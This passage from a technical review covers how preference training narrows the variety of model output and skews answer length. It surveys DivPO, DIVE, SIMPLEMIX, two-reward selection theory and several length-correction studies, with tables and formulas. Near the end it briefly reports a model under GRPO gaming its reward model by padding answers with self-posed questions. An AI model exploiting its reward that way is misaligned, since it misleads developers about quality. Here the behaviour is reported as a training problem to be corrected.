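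$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their original probabilities to a power above one. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, and α equals β, which makes the power 2. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives about 69% and 31%. Further rounds would widen the gap, as in the earlier example of a model that scores its answers by plain log-probability.

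Two answers that started at 50% each would stay there, because the bonus only helps an answer that is already more likely. Typicality bias is therefore a poor explanation for the overuse of "goblin". At first, an answer with the word was presumably less likely than a similar answer without it, so a bonus for likely text would have favored the answer without it.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, Zhang and colleagues found that people tended to rate the more probable answer as more helpful. An answer whose average log-probability per token was one standard deviation higher had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful, depending on which of two large pretrained models was used to compute the probabilities.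 The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

However, the more probable of two equally correct answers may also have been clearer or more complete, in which case people had good reason to prefer it.

It is also hard to calculate from these estimates how much training would reduce diversity. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, the total is 100 times the average, so 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. With β at 0.1, the power is then 1.06, and a 60/40 split becomes 61/39. If 0.57 applied to the whole answer, the power would be 6.7 and the split would become 94/6. The HelpSteer result is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

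A second test covered four preference datasets and five pretrained models. Each model assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer more than half the time (51.6% to 61.7%). On UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, the rates were 57.5% to 60.2%, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters. But the test did not control for quality, so the preferred answers may have been more probable because they were better.

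Preference data can't account for every loss of diversity. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some model families lose most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. On some data, some models even produce answers more varied than their target.

The lost variety may still be recoverable. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, instead of just one answer. In creative writing, the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. Even if a model almost always gives the same joke when asked for one, its most likely list of five can contain different jokes. The stated probabilities may matter little, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a list without them worked about as well.

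### Two preferences instead of one

Long answers come to dominate in the two-type example because every judgement favours them. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when judgements follow different preferences in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. Earlier theory had shown that repeated selection by a single reward drives a model towards the answers with the highest reward. They added a second reward and chose between the two at random for each selection.

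In their model, a program draws a pool of answers from the current model. It applies the first reward with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and selects one answer, with higher-scoring answers more likely to win. The next model then reproduces the distribution of selected answers exactly. (With a pool of two and a single reward, this is the two-type example.) For a very large pool, the new probability of an answer is

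$$p_{t+1}(y)=p_t(y)\left(q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{Z_1}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{Z_2}\right)$$

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the averages of e^(r₁) and e^(r₂) over the current model's answers. An answer becomes more common when the expression in brackets is above 1.

Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the model can keep both groups of favourite answers indefinitely. The two groups must not overlap, and the starting model must already produce answers from both. Answers outside the two groups must become less likely in every round. Each reward must also score its own favourites clearly higher than the other's. Otherwise, it keeps strengthening the other's favourites too, an effect they call leakage.

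When each reward is constant within a group, they measure leakage by κ = e^(−Δ), where Δ is the difference between the scores that a reward gives to its own favourites and to the other group. If κ is the same for both rewards and small enough compared with q and 1 − q, the long-run share a of the first group satisfies

$$\frac{q-\kappa}{1-\kappa}\;\le\; a\;\le\;\frac{q}{1-\kappa}$$

Suppose one judge prefers long answers in 95% of mixed pairs, the other prefers short ones just as strongly, and the first makes 60% of the selections. Then κ is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and the share of long answers settles between 58% and 63%. As κ approaches zero, this share approaches q. If the judges' preferences are only 60/40, κ is 0.67 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

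The size of the pool matters a great deal. If the same two judges choose between only two answers at a time, the share of long answers grows by 0.18p(1 − p) per round. This is always positive, so the share keeps rising towards 100% and reaches about 98% after 20 rounds. This happens because a judge can't choose a short answer if the pool doesn't contain one. When 1% of answers are short, a pair contains a short answer only about 2% of the time, while a pool of 500 nearly always does. With pairs, the mix is stable only if the two judges' influence is exactly balanced, and even then nothing restores an answer type that has become rare. The smallest pool in Falahati and colleagues' test of pool size had 16 answers.

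The theory also describes a model that copies selected answers. This is closer to the supervised fine-tuning in OpenAI's feedback loop than to DPO, which can push a model well beyond the answers in its training data.

Falahati and colleagues tested the idea on text with a small GPT-2-style model and two target lengths, each used for half of the selections. A text lost one point of reward for every word it was over or under the target. A text one word off was 14% as likely to be selected as one that hit the target exactly. They started with a pool of 1,000 Wikipedia passages and ran 20 rounds. In each round, they selected 200 texts from the pool, fine-tuned the model on them, had it write 200 new texts, and added those that passed the same selection to the pool.

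The model kept more entropy in its text lengths the further apart the two targets were, and it did not settle on a single compromise length. This agrees with the theory, which requires clearly separate favourites. But the program added new texts to the pool instead of replacing the old ones, and the simulations in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* suggest that this alone slows the loss. Varied lengths also don't imply varied content, since a model could give the same advice in 50 words and in 150.

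The balance between rewards seems to matter more in practice than in the idealised theory. In an experiment with an image model, two rewards each favoured a different one of ten image classes. After 25 rounds, the entropy of the classes was 1.58 bits when the rewards were applied equally often, but only 0.05 bits when they were split 30/70. The second figure is about the same as with a single reward, whereas a 30/70 mix of two classes would have an entropy of 0.88 bits.

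The experiment closest to the training of a chat assistant used Qwen-2.5-1.5B, with one outside scorer for helpfulness and another for safety. In each of 30 rounds, the model wrote 500 answers and was trained on the selected ones. When the two scorers had equal influence, about 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% when only one scorer made the selections. Two scorers protect diversity only where they disagree. If both give higher scores to long answers, or to answers containing a particular word, alternating between them strengthens that preference, just as a single scorer would.

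## Choosing and mixing pairs to preserve diversity

Developers can counter the loss of variety from repeated selection by giving unusual answers an advantage when they turn scores into pairs. When they collect answers, they can also keep old ones or draw on several models.

### A rare good answer against a common poor one

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed only the rule that picks the pair. For each prompt, their method, DivPO, works as follows:

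1. The model writes a pool of answers.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The program forms a top group and a bottom group from the same score bands as Wu and colleagues' length rule, with ρ again setting the width of each band as a share of the range of scores.
4. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the chosen one, and the least unusual answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
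5. DPO trains the model on the pair in the ordinary way.

Within each band, DivPO selects answers by rarity instead of length. Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of rarity: low probability under the model, use of words that few other answers in the group contain, and a language model's choice of the most and least unusual answers.

Suppose a model answers "Suggest a pet for a small flat" five times. An answer with a diversity value near 1 is of a kind the model seldom writes.

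| Answer | Score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| A: a cat, with good reasons | 9.0 | 0.2 |
| B: two goldfish, with good reasons | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| C: a stick insect, with thin reasons | 7.0 | 0.9 |
| D: a cat, with no reasons | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| E: a parrot, with no mention of noise | 4.0 | 0.6 |

Pairing the highest score with the lowest matches A with E. Training on that pair makes the model suggest cats, already its usual suggestion, even more often. With ρ at 30%, the bands are 1.5 points wide, so the top group is A and B and the bottom group is D and E. DivPO then pairs B with D, and the model learns to suggest goldfish more often and to give careless recommendations of cats less often. The contrast in quality is weaker, since the two scores differ by 3 points instead of 5. With ρ at 50%, C enters the top group and replaces B in the pair, and the difference falls to 2.

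### Personas, word lists and stories

Lanchantin and colleagues tested the rule on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first task, the model invented characters, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a fixed format. Before training, it named more than 10% of them Astrid. The reward depended only on whether the format was valid, so all valid characters scored the same and DivPO could pair the rarest with the most common. It also paired valid outputs with invalid ones, as ordinary DPO did.

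The table covers 10,000 character descriptions per model. Diversity is the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. "Online" means the model wrote new answers throughout training. The DivPO rows use word rarity to choose pairs.

| | Diversity | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% |
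| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the percentage-point difference between the last two rows. Online DivPO was more than six times as diverse as online DPO, and a separate reward model, ArmoRM, rated the characters from both about equally. The first row overstates the untrained model's diversity, because that model produced fewer valid characters and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

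In the second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. It wrote 100 lists per title, and ArmoRM scored them. For this task, DivPO measured rarity by probability. The table shows how many different words appeared in 16 lists for the same title, and how often ArmoRM preferred the trained model's lists to the untrained model's.

| | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
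| Before training | 47.8 | |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 20% | 44.4 | 75.9% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity at similar win rates. That increase comes from the row with ρ at 30%, where the win rate is 16 points below DPO's. The gain in different words is about 10% when the win rate is nearly the same as DPO's. Lanchantin and colleagues also varied DPO's β and the randomness of sampling, and neither change gave more variety than DivPO at the same quality. The rule therefore seems to improve the trade-off between quality and variety without removing it. ArmoRM both picked the training pairs and judged the results, so any bias it has would count as quality here.

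For the third task, the untrained model turned each word list into a one-paragraph story. With ρ at 30%, sixteen stories from DivPO's lists contained 814 different words, compared with 708 for DPO's lists. ArmoRM scored the DivPO stories slightly lower. The word counts aren't adjusted for length, so longer stories could explain some of the difference.

### Reusing earlier answers in mathematics

Sampling more answers can reduce variety, even though it gives more chances to find unusual ones. In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) trained Mistral-7B for up to six rounds on its own solutions to two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. They used a program to check each final answer against the known result, then paired correct solutions as the chosen answers with incorrect ones as the rejected answers, using at most five pairs per problem. When the model wrote 50 solutions per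 problem instead of 10, with nothing else changed, it ended up less diverse. This may be because more samples give more problems a full set of five pairs, so the model trains on more of its own text.

DIVE also keeps the solutions from all earlier rounds in the pool and trains on a varied subset of the pool. To choose the subset, it embeds each solution and discards extreme outliers. It then starts with a random solution and repeatedly adds whichever one makes the set most diverse.

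Suppose the problem is to find 15% of 80. Solution P multiplies 80 by 0.15, and Q does the same in slightly different words. R adds 10% and 5%, S divides 80 by 20 and multiplies by 3, and T reaches 12 after a page of irrelevant text. The filter removes T, which would otherwise look like the most diverse choice. If the program starts with P, it then adds S, which is farthest from P at a distance of 0.5. Q is 0.05 from P and 0.5 from S, while R is 0.4 from P and 0.3 from S. Adding Q would give the set an average pairwise distance of 0.35, and adding R would give 0.40, so the program adds R next.

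The table gives the results of each method's best round. The diversity columns cover correct solutions only.

| | Distinct word runs | Embedding distance | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 10 solutions | 0.345 | 0.111 | 70.4% | 97.6% |
| GSM8K, 50 solutions | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, 50 solutions, DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
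| MATH, 10 solutions | 0.647 | 0.247 | 17.6% | 58.0% |
| MATH, 50 solutions | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, 50 solutions, DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

DIVE selected its training data using the same two diversity measures as the table, which gives it an advantage on them. But its variety also increased when measured with two other embedding models and by counting different chains of equations. The added variety did not help the model solve more problems. The share solved within 50 attempts, which useful new approaches should have raised, fell slightly on both datasets.

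Qin and colleagues found that keeping old solutions preserved more diversity than replacing them with new ones. In one run, they added ten new solutions per problem each round and kept all the old ones, so the pool grew to 60 by the sixth round. In the other, they matched those pool sizes with fresh samples alone, which took 210 solutions per problem in total. They conclude that diversity lost early is hard to recover. This agrees with the simulations in which a rare component survived only when new samples were added to the old ones. Correct solutions to the easiest problems lost 44% of their diversity over the rounds, compared with 20% for the hardest problems.

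### Does a larger pool help a biased scorer?

DIVE's program checks only the final answer, so it has no bias toward long solutions that a larger pool could amplify. The chosen solutions could still differ in length from the rejected ones, for example if wrong solutions tend to be longer.

DivPO depends on a reward model, whose biases can affect the pairs much more when the pool has 100 answers. With the mildly biased judge from the earlier best-of-K example, the best and worst answers differ in length by 0.78 standard deviations in a pool of seven and by 1.44 in a pool of 100. DivPO's bands reduce this length gap because the pair no longer has to consist of the two extremes. With ρ at 30%, the gap would be about 0.9 if rarity were unrelated to length. The gap in quality would shrink in the same proportion.

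Rarity can depend heavily on length, however. Lanchantin and colleagues measured rarity for the word lists as the negative total log-probability of the answer, which rises with nearly every extra token. This measure would tend to choose the longest full-length answer in the top band and reject the shortest in the bottom band, the exact reverse of Wu and colleagues' length rule. The average log-probability per token, which Lanchantin and colleagues used for the characters, largely avoids this.

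Lists of five words can't get much longer, but the measure can still favour long, uncommon words that split into several tokens. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model's lists relied on "witness" and "global", while the DivPO model's included "perspicacious", "inscrutable" and "fathomless". This is only one title, but it suggests how rewarding rarity could introduce its own style bias.

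DivPO puts unusual answers on the chosen side and typical ones on the rejected side, so any feature that makes an answer unusual helps to predict the label. DIVE looks for variety among both correct and incorrect solutions, so such features should largely cancel out. Neither Lanchantin and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues report the length or formatting of their trained models' answers, so the effect of both methods on these biases is unknown.

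### Different answers can be worse answers

Qin and colleagues added their outlier filter because choosing purely for variety could lower accuracy. Li and Khashabi (2025) found a similar problem outside mathematics. *SIMPLEMIX* takes half of its pairs from the model in training and half from UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models. One outside reward model labels all the pairs, and DPO then trains the model on them.

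They considered whether UltraFeedback helps because its answers are more varied. If so, making the model's own answers more varied should help too. They tested this by raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, and by repeatedly asking the model for a different answer to the same prompt. In both cases, the reward model picked the best and worst of four answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

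| Training pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Average of eight benchmarks | Average reward of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 60.9 | |
| Own answers, temperature 1 | 26.9% | 60.2 | −9.4 |
| Own answers, temperature 2 | 26.8% | 59.4 | −10.6 |
| Own answers, temperature 3 | 26.2% | 58.8 | −10.8 |
| Own answers, asked to differ | 21.4% | 58.3 | −10.8 |
| Half own, half UltraFeedback | 29.4% | 63.1 | −3.4 |

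Li and Khashabi explain that more varied answers often fall into "low-reward regions", meaning that they are different but poor. They came to the same view after reading samples. A model that prompts itself for a fourth way to improve sleep, for example, may well suggest something useless.

Low reward can't fully explain the gap, because the answers at temperature 3 and the answers on request had the same average reward, but the resulting models were almost five points apart. The labels may account for some of this. The first answer in each set was an ordinary one, and the later ones came from a prompt that asked for something different. If the ordinary answer usually scored best, training would have taught the model to avoid whatever distinguished the others, as in other multi-step methods. The mixed pairs also had a far higher average reward than the model's ordinary samples at temperature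 1, so the comparison is better evidence about quality than about how much variety is useful.

When Li and Khashabi trained on only part of UltraFeedback, choosing the pairs with the highest total reward generally worked better than choosing those whose two answers differed most. Mixing in only the best 40% of UltraFeedback improved the combined method further.

The best source of pairs also depended on the task. Compared with training on UltraFeedback, training on the model's own answers (on-policy training) raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.7 points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but lowered it by 2.9 in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. To check whether length explained this, Li and Khashabi compared win rates among answers of similar length, and the advantage of on-policy training did not grow as answers got longer. This is evidence that length doesn't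 explain the gap between tasks, but it doesn't test whether either kind of data makes the model write more.

### Outside answers first, the model's own later

The value of a varied pool may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained several models for two rounds, each on either UltraFeedback's answers or the model's own. PairRM, the small ranking model from the AIPO experiments, labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates and average answer lengths in characters.

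| First round | Second round | Zephyr win rate | Zephyr length | Llama-3 win rate | Llama-3 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8.1% | 824 | 24.6% | 1,924 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 20.8% | 1,903 | 27.7% | 1,605 |
| Own answers | None | 13.7% | 1,278 | 34.0% | 2,014 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 23.8% | 1,757 | 27.8% | 1,723 |
| UltraFeedback | Own answers | 33.3% | 2,575 | 40.6% | 2,094 |
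| Own answers | UltraFeedback | 22.2% | 1,656 | 36.4% | 2,010 |
| Own answers | Own answers | 19.2% | 1,746 | 44.5% | 2,473 |

Zephyr had no earlier preference training in this experiment, and it did best when trained on UltraFeedback first and then on its own answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had preference training, gained more from its own answers throughout. Phi-2, the smallest of the three main models, gained more from UltraFeedback in every comparison, and a first round of training on its own answers made it worse.

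Sun and colleagues propose that training has two stages. In the first, the model has not yet learned what the scorer prefers, and varied answers show it a wide range. In the second, it can write fairly good answers, and the quality of the pairs matters more. To separate the effect of variety from that of on-policy sampling, they trained Zephyr on answers written by Llama-3. Like UltraFeedback's answers, these were not Zephyr's own, but they all came from one model and were better on average. In the first round, the Llama-3 answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 answers raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for further training on UltraFeedback.

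This control works well for on-policy sampling but less well for diversity. Sun and colleagues define diversity as the difference in log-probability between the chosen and rejected answers. By this measure, two entirely different answers with equal probability would have zero diversity, and two similar answers of very different lengths could have high diversity. UltraFeedback's pairs also combine answers from strong and weak models, so they probably differ more clearly in quality than two samples from Llama-3. That difference in quality might be what helps a model early in preference training.

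Developers who follow the recommendation to finish with on-policy data should expect longer answers. For both Zephyr and Llama-3, a second round on the model's own answers always produced longer output than a second round on UltraFeedback, and the best sequence for Zephyr tripled the original length of its answers. The win rates adjust for length, so the gain is probably not just padding.

Sun and colleagues use PairRM to compare a model's answers with UltraFeedback's, and place the model in the first stage if UltraFeedback's win more often. They acknowledge that the result depends on the scorer. If PairRM favours long answers, a model could enter the second stage partly by writing more, and Zephyr's answers more than doubled in length during the training round that moved it into that stage. The test also made one wrong prediction. After Zephyr's first round of training on its own answers,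 the test placed it in the second stage, but it still gained more from UltraFeedback.

### One source or four

Curci and colleagues' test with nine writers measured benchmark scores, not how varied the trained models' answers were. Schaffelder and Gatt (November 2025) examined output more directly in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, though they used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. They started with about 13,500 questions that had human answers. For one dataset, a Llama-3.1 model wrote new answers to all of the questions. For another, that model and three similar-sized models from other developers each answered a quarter. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on each dataset.

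The perplexity columns show how unlikely the fine-tuned model's answers were under the original Llama model, so a higher number means less typical text. For the self-preference columns, the fine-tuned models compared summaries of 100 news articles. These columns give the average preference score of Llama's summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus that of the other summaries. The summaries came from small models when the 8B model judged and from medium-sized models when the 70B model judged.

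| Training answers | 8B perplexity | 8B self-preference | 70B perplexity | 70B self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.258 | 1.20 | 0.238 |
| Llama only | 1.26 | 0.193 | 1.15 | 0.179 |
| Four models | 1.38 | 0.159 | 1.26 | 0.126 |
| People | 2.68 | −0.013 | 2.41 | 0.060 |

With four sources, the models wrote less predictable text and showed less self-preference than with one. Schaffelder and Gatt also report that using several sources helped to preserve variety of wording, but they found no significant differences in variety of meaning using embeddings. All these measures use one answer per question, so they don't show whether the model would give more varied answers to the same question. For example, a model that always gave the same unusual advice about sleep could have high perplexity, meaning its text is hard to predict, but no response diversity.

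The single source was always a Llama model, so the comparison is between familiar and mostly unfamiliar training text as well as between one source and several. A dataset written entirely by Qwen might have lowered self-preference just as much. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of diversity from the wider effects of mixing different models.

The self-preference figures need similar caution. They don't correct for quality, but every judge saw the same summaries, so better Llama summaries can't explain the differences between rows. Some of the differences could arise because a judge became worse at judging. After training on human answers, the 8B judge gave each summary writer almost exactly a 50% chance of winning, as a judge that guesses would. Lower self-preference also did not always come with a weaker preference for machine writing. The 70B judge's preference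 for model-written summaries over human ones was 0.62 before training and 0.61 after training on four medium-sized models.

### When more variety means less bias

Only Schaffelder and Gatt measured output variety and a judging bias on the same models, and both improved when the sources were more varied. Sun and colleagues tracked answer length but measured variety only in the training pairs, using a definition of variety that length can distort. DivPO and DIVE clearly increased variety but provide no evidence about length or formatting. The clearest measured conflict is between variety and the reward model's scores in DivPO, and part of it could be harmless if those scores are themselves biased.

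Selecting for rarity should reduce a bias only when the biased feature is already common. Suppose nine of ten good answers to a prompt contain a list. A rule like DivPO's would tend to choose the one without a list, which works against the overuse of lists. But if only one good answer in ten mentions a goblin, the same rule would tend to choose that answer and help the word spread. The rule would favour the word less as it became common, whereas a scorer with a fixed preference for the word would keep favouring it.

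A scorer's bias can also limit which answers the rule chooses from. Suppose long answers score between 8 and 9, equally good short answers score 6 because the scorer favours length, and the worst answer scores 4. With ρ at 30%, the top group starts at 7.5 and contains only long answers. The trained model might then suggest many more kinds of pet, but in answers that are all the same length.

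## What happens when training data are corrected for length

Wu and colleagues' ρ rule picks short answers as winners, and DICE subtracts a fixed amount per character from an answer's score. Both corrections assume that the scorer prefers long answers. In two experiments from late 2026, the training pairs favoured short answers, and DPO made the models write far too little.

### A judge that preferred short essays

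*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* tried to make a model's Chinese essays sound less formulaic. The model was a further-trained Qwen3-0.6B, which is very small, and a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, judged the essays. The judge compared 382 pairs of essays twice, with the order swapped the second time, and gave the same verdict both times on 307 of them. It chose the shorter essay in 68% of those 307 pairs.

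The prompts asked for about 300 characters. The table gives the median length of the essays from each training run.

| Training | Pairs | Median length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 237 |
| DPO | 89 | 151 |
| DPO | 240 | 75 |
| DPO, lengths within 30 characters | 90 | 121 |
| DPO with an imitation term, weight 0.3 | 240 | 173 |
| DPO with an imitation term, weight 0.1 | 240 | 156 |

The paper's text gives 170, 246 and 213 characters for the last three runs, all roughly 40% above the table's figures. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but its similar size in all three runs suggests that the essays were generated with different settings. The table is safer for comparisons because, according to its caption, every run used the same settings.

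Part of the judge's preference for shorter essays may have been reasonable. Its most common complaint was repetition, and an essay stuck in a loop may well be longer than others. The repetition disappeared after the first run. But after DPO on the full set of pairs, the model wrote 75 characters when asked for 300, which is far shorter than a reader would want.

### Why balancing the lengths did not help

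The study first balanced length over the whole dataset and reports, without giving a figure, that this did not help. A dataset balanced this way can still favor shorter essays. If the chosen essay is 40 characters shorter than the rejected one in two pairs and 80 characters longer in a third, the average length gap is zero, but the shorter essay is chosen in two of the three pairs. DPO compares the two answers within each pair, so a longer chosen answer on one prompt doesn't necessarily offset a shorter one on another.

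The next attempt used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 30 characters. The judge still picked the shorter essay in 62% of them. It also rewarded conversational writing, which tends to be brief because it leaves out formal connectives and closing summaries. A model that learns this style will write shorter essays, even if the chosen and rejected essays in its training data are equally long.

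According to the table, training on the close pairs did not help. The model trained on them wrote essays of 121 characters, compared with 151 for a model trained on about the same number of uncorrected pairs. Each kind of training was run only once, so the difference could be chance.

What did help was a small supervised term that trains the model to imitate the chosen essays:

$$\text{loss}=\text{DPO loss}-w\cdot\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

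Here |y_w| is the number of tokens in the chosen essay and w is the weight of the added term. DPO alone can make the chosen essay less likely, and the added term penalises that. If the average log-probability per token of a chosen essay drops from −1.0 to −1.5, the term adds 0.05 to the loss when w is 0.1.

The term probably also discourages the model from stopping early. A chosen 230-character essay continues past the 75th character, so a model that gives the essay a high probability can't be very likely to stop there. The study doesn't test this explanation.

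The essays lost their conversational style again with w at 0.3 but kept it with w at 0.1, where their length doubled from 75 characters to 156. This only partly repaired the length, which was still a third shorter than before any preference training and about half the requested length.

The samples are very small. In 24 comparisons on eight prompts, the judge preferred the repaired model's essays to the untrained model's 77% of the time, counting ties as half, with a 95% interval from 60% to 92%. By the paper's calculation, detecting a true preference of 70% takes about 60 pairs. The same judge also labelled the training data, so the test counts its preference for short essays as a measure of quality. In the 16 comparisons between essays of similar length, the win rate was 69%.

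### When the chosen answer is nearly always shorter

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) wanted a model to answer questions from memory about 265 articles in QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about the articles. GPT-5-mini then wrote questions with correct answers and short explanations. Those answers and explanations became the chosen responses, and Llama's replies to the same questions became the rejected ones.

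On multiple-choice questions, the chosen answers averaged 61 words and the rejected ones 135. The rejected answer was longer in 98% of pairs, so a reader could almost always identify the chosen answer by length alone. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. For example, on a question about how the last man on Earth reacts to the Chrysler Building, both answers give option C and explain it sensibly, but the 76-word answer is marked as chosen and the 116-word answer as rejected.

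Ordinary DPO on these pairs cut the model's average answer from 28 words to 15, far below the length of the chosen answers. Half of the answers had five words or fewer, such as "Answer: B." Yamamoto and Kawahara explain that when training makes long, correct answers less likely, it also discourages the model from stating its reasons. Accuracy fell from 56.2% to 54.6%. The shortening depended on the training settings; at twice the learning rate, answers averaged 223 words, and only 64% were in a usable format.

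To correct the pairs, GPT-5-mini checks each rejected answer against the source article. If the answer is wrong, DPO trains on the pair as usual. If it is right, the method swaps the labels and gives the pair a weight of w:

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}-\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\bigr) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong}\\[4pt]-w\,\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_l)-s(y_w)\bigr) & \text{if it is right}\end{cases}\qquad w=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

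When the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer, p, is one third, the weight w is 0.5. Out of 300 pairs, the 100 with a wrong answer then push the model towards the short style with a weight of 1, and the other 200 push it away with a weight of 0.5, so the two effects cancel. The 100 pairs with a wrong answer still teach the model which facts are right. The answers in each of the other 200 pairs differ little in their facts, so swapping their labels should do little harm.

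(The version they trained adds a confidence weight for each pair and a penalty if a correct rejected answer becomes less likely than it was at the start.)

The cancellation is exact only on average, at the start of training, and if the difference in style is the same in every pair. That difference varies somewhat between pairs because the lengths of the rejected answers vary widely.

The method reached 59.2% accuracy after training on half of the preference data, and the best results from three runs averaged 58.6%. Dropping the pairs with a correct rejected answer and running ordinary DPO on the rest gave 56.1% at the same learning rate, so the swapped pairs seem to matter. Yamamoto and Kawahara also tried SamPO, an existing method that corrects only for length by computing both answers' scores from the same number of tokens. It reached 57.3%, but the correction didn't stop the model's answers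 from shrinking to two words.

### The cost of swapping labels

The corrected model averaged 200 words per answer at its best point and 382 by the end of training. Some of this text was useful, because the model recalled the story before choosing an option, and what it recalled often included the correct answer. But by the end, 14% of its answers reached the length limit. In one of these, the model chose an option immediately and then repeated the same sentence 23 times. Of the answers that reached the limit but still named an option, 44.5% were correct, compared with 60.0% of the others.

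Label swapping is a likely cause. In two thirds of the pairs, training lowered the probability of GPT-5-mini's answer, including its end marker. In early runs, the model lost the ability to end its answers. Yamamoto and Kawahara then left the end marker out of the scores, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

They tested the method again on facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. Training on text about the facts had brought Llama-3.1-8B to 88.5% accuracy. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 73.8%, and the corrected version raised it to 98.2%, but 18% of the corrected model's answers were longer than 1,000 words. In a sample of 300 such answers, 95% of the sentences were repeats, and one sentence about the Hungarian national football team appeared 113 times. The judge accepted nearly all of these answers because they contained the right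 fact, so the accuracy figure does not reflect the repetition. With the same method, answers from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E2B averaged only 33 and 10 words, so swapping labels does not always cause repetition.

### A corporate model that wrote too much

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026), DPO made answers longer, which is the more familiar effect. The paper describes how the company T-Tech built a mainly Russian-language model for more than 200 internal applications. The developers tested their corrections on Qwen3-8B before using the final recipe on a larger model. The table gives results on a Russian version of Arena-Hard.

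| Training | Average length (tokens) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1,388 | 74.9% |
| DPO | 2,064 | 85.1% |
| DPO, rebalanced towards shorter chosen answers | 2,010 | 85.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, length penalty | 1,274 | 82.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, length penalty and stronger KL penalty | 1,220 | 86.0% |

Tsymboi and colleagues write that DPO "nearly doubled" the length, but their figures show a rise of 49%. Rebalancing the pairs reduced the length by only 54 tokens. They don't describe the rebalanced data in enough detail to explain why the reduction was so small, though the AI-flavor study had the same disappointing result with pairs skewed in the opposite direction.

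They then switched to GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt. With only a reward model's score to guide it, the model learned to pose extra questions to itself and answer those too. To stop this, the developers compared the length of each answer with that of a larger Qwen model's answer to the same prompt. The penalty appears to begin when an answer is 10% longer and to reach full strength at 30%. (The printed formula uses the plain ratio of the lengths, which would penalise nearly every answer, so this follows the paper's description of the thresholds as deviations.)

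On that reading, an answer that is 20% too long loses half of a positive reward, so a reward of 4 becomes 2. The formula lowers a reward of −4 to −6, because halving it to −2 would reward the model for padding a bad answer. Tsymboi and colleagues also tried simpler penalties, but these still let the model exploit the reward. They also made the KL penalty ten times stronger, which keeps the model closer to where it started.

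The final version scored about a point higher than DPO with 41% fewer tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the length penalty, because the training method also changed.

In another part of the project, the developers rewarded the model for meeting formal instructions that a program could check, and this produced answers that were too short. When told to answer a user's question about allergies as an acrostic of the word "EXAMPLE", the model wrote only the seven letters, one per line. The developers fixed this by also penalising any answer that a reward model scored below the average for a stronger model's answers to the same prompt.

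### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

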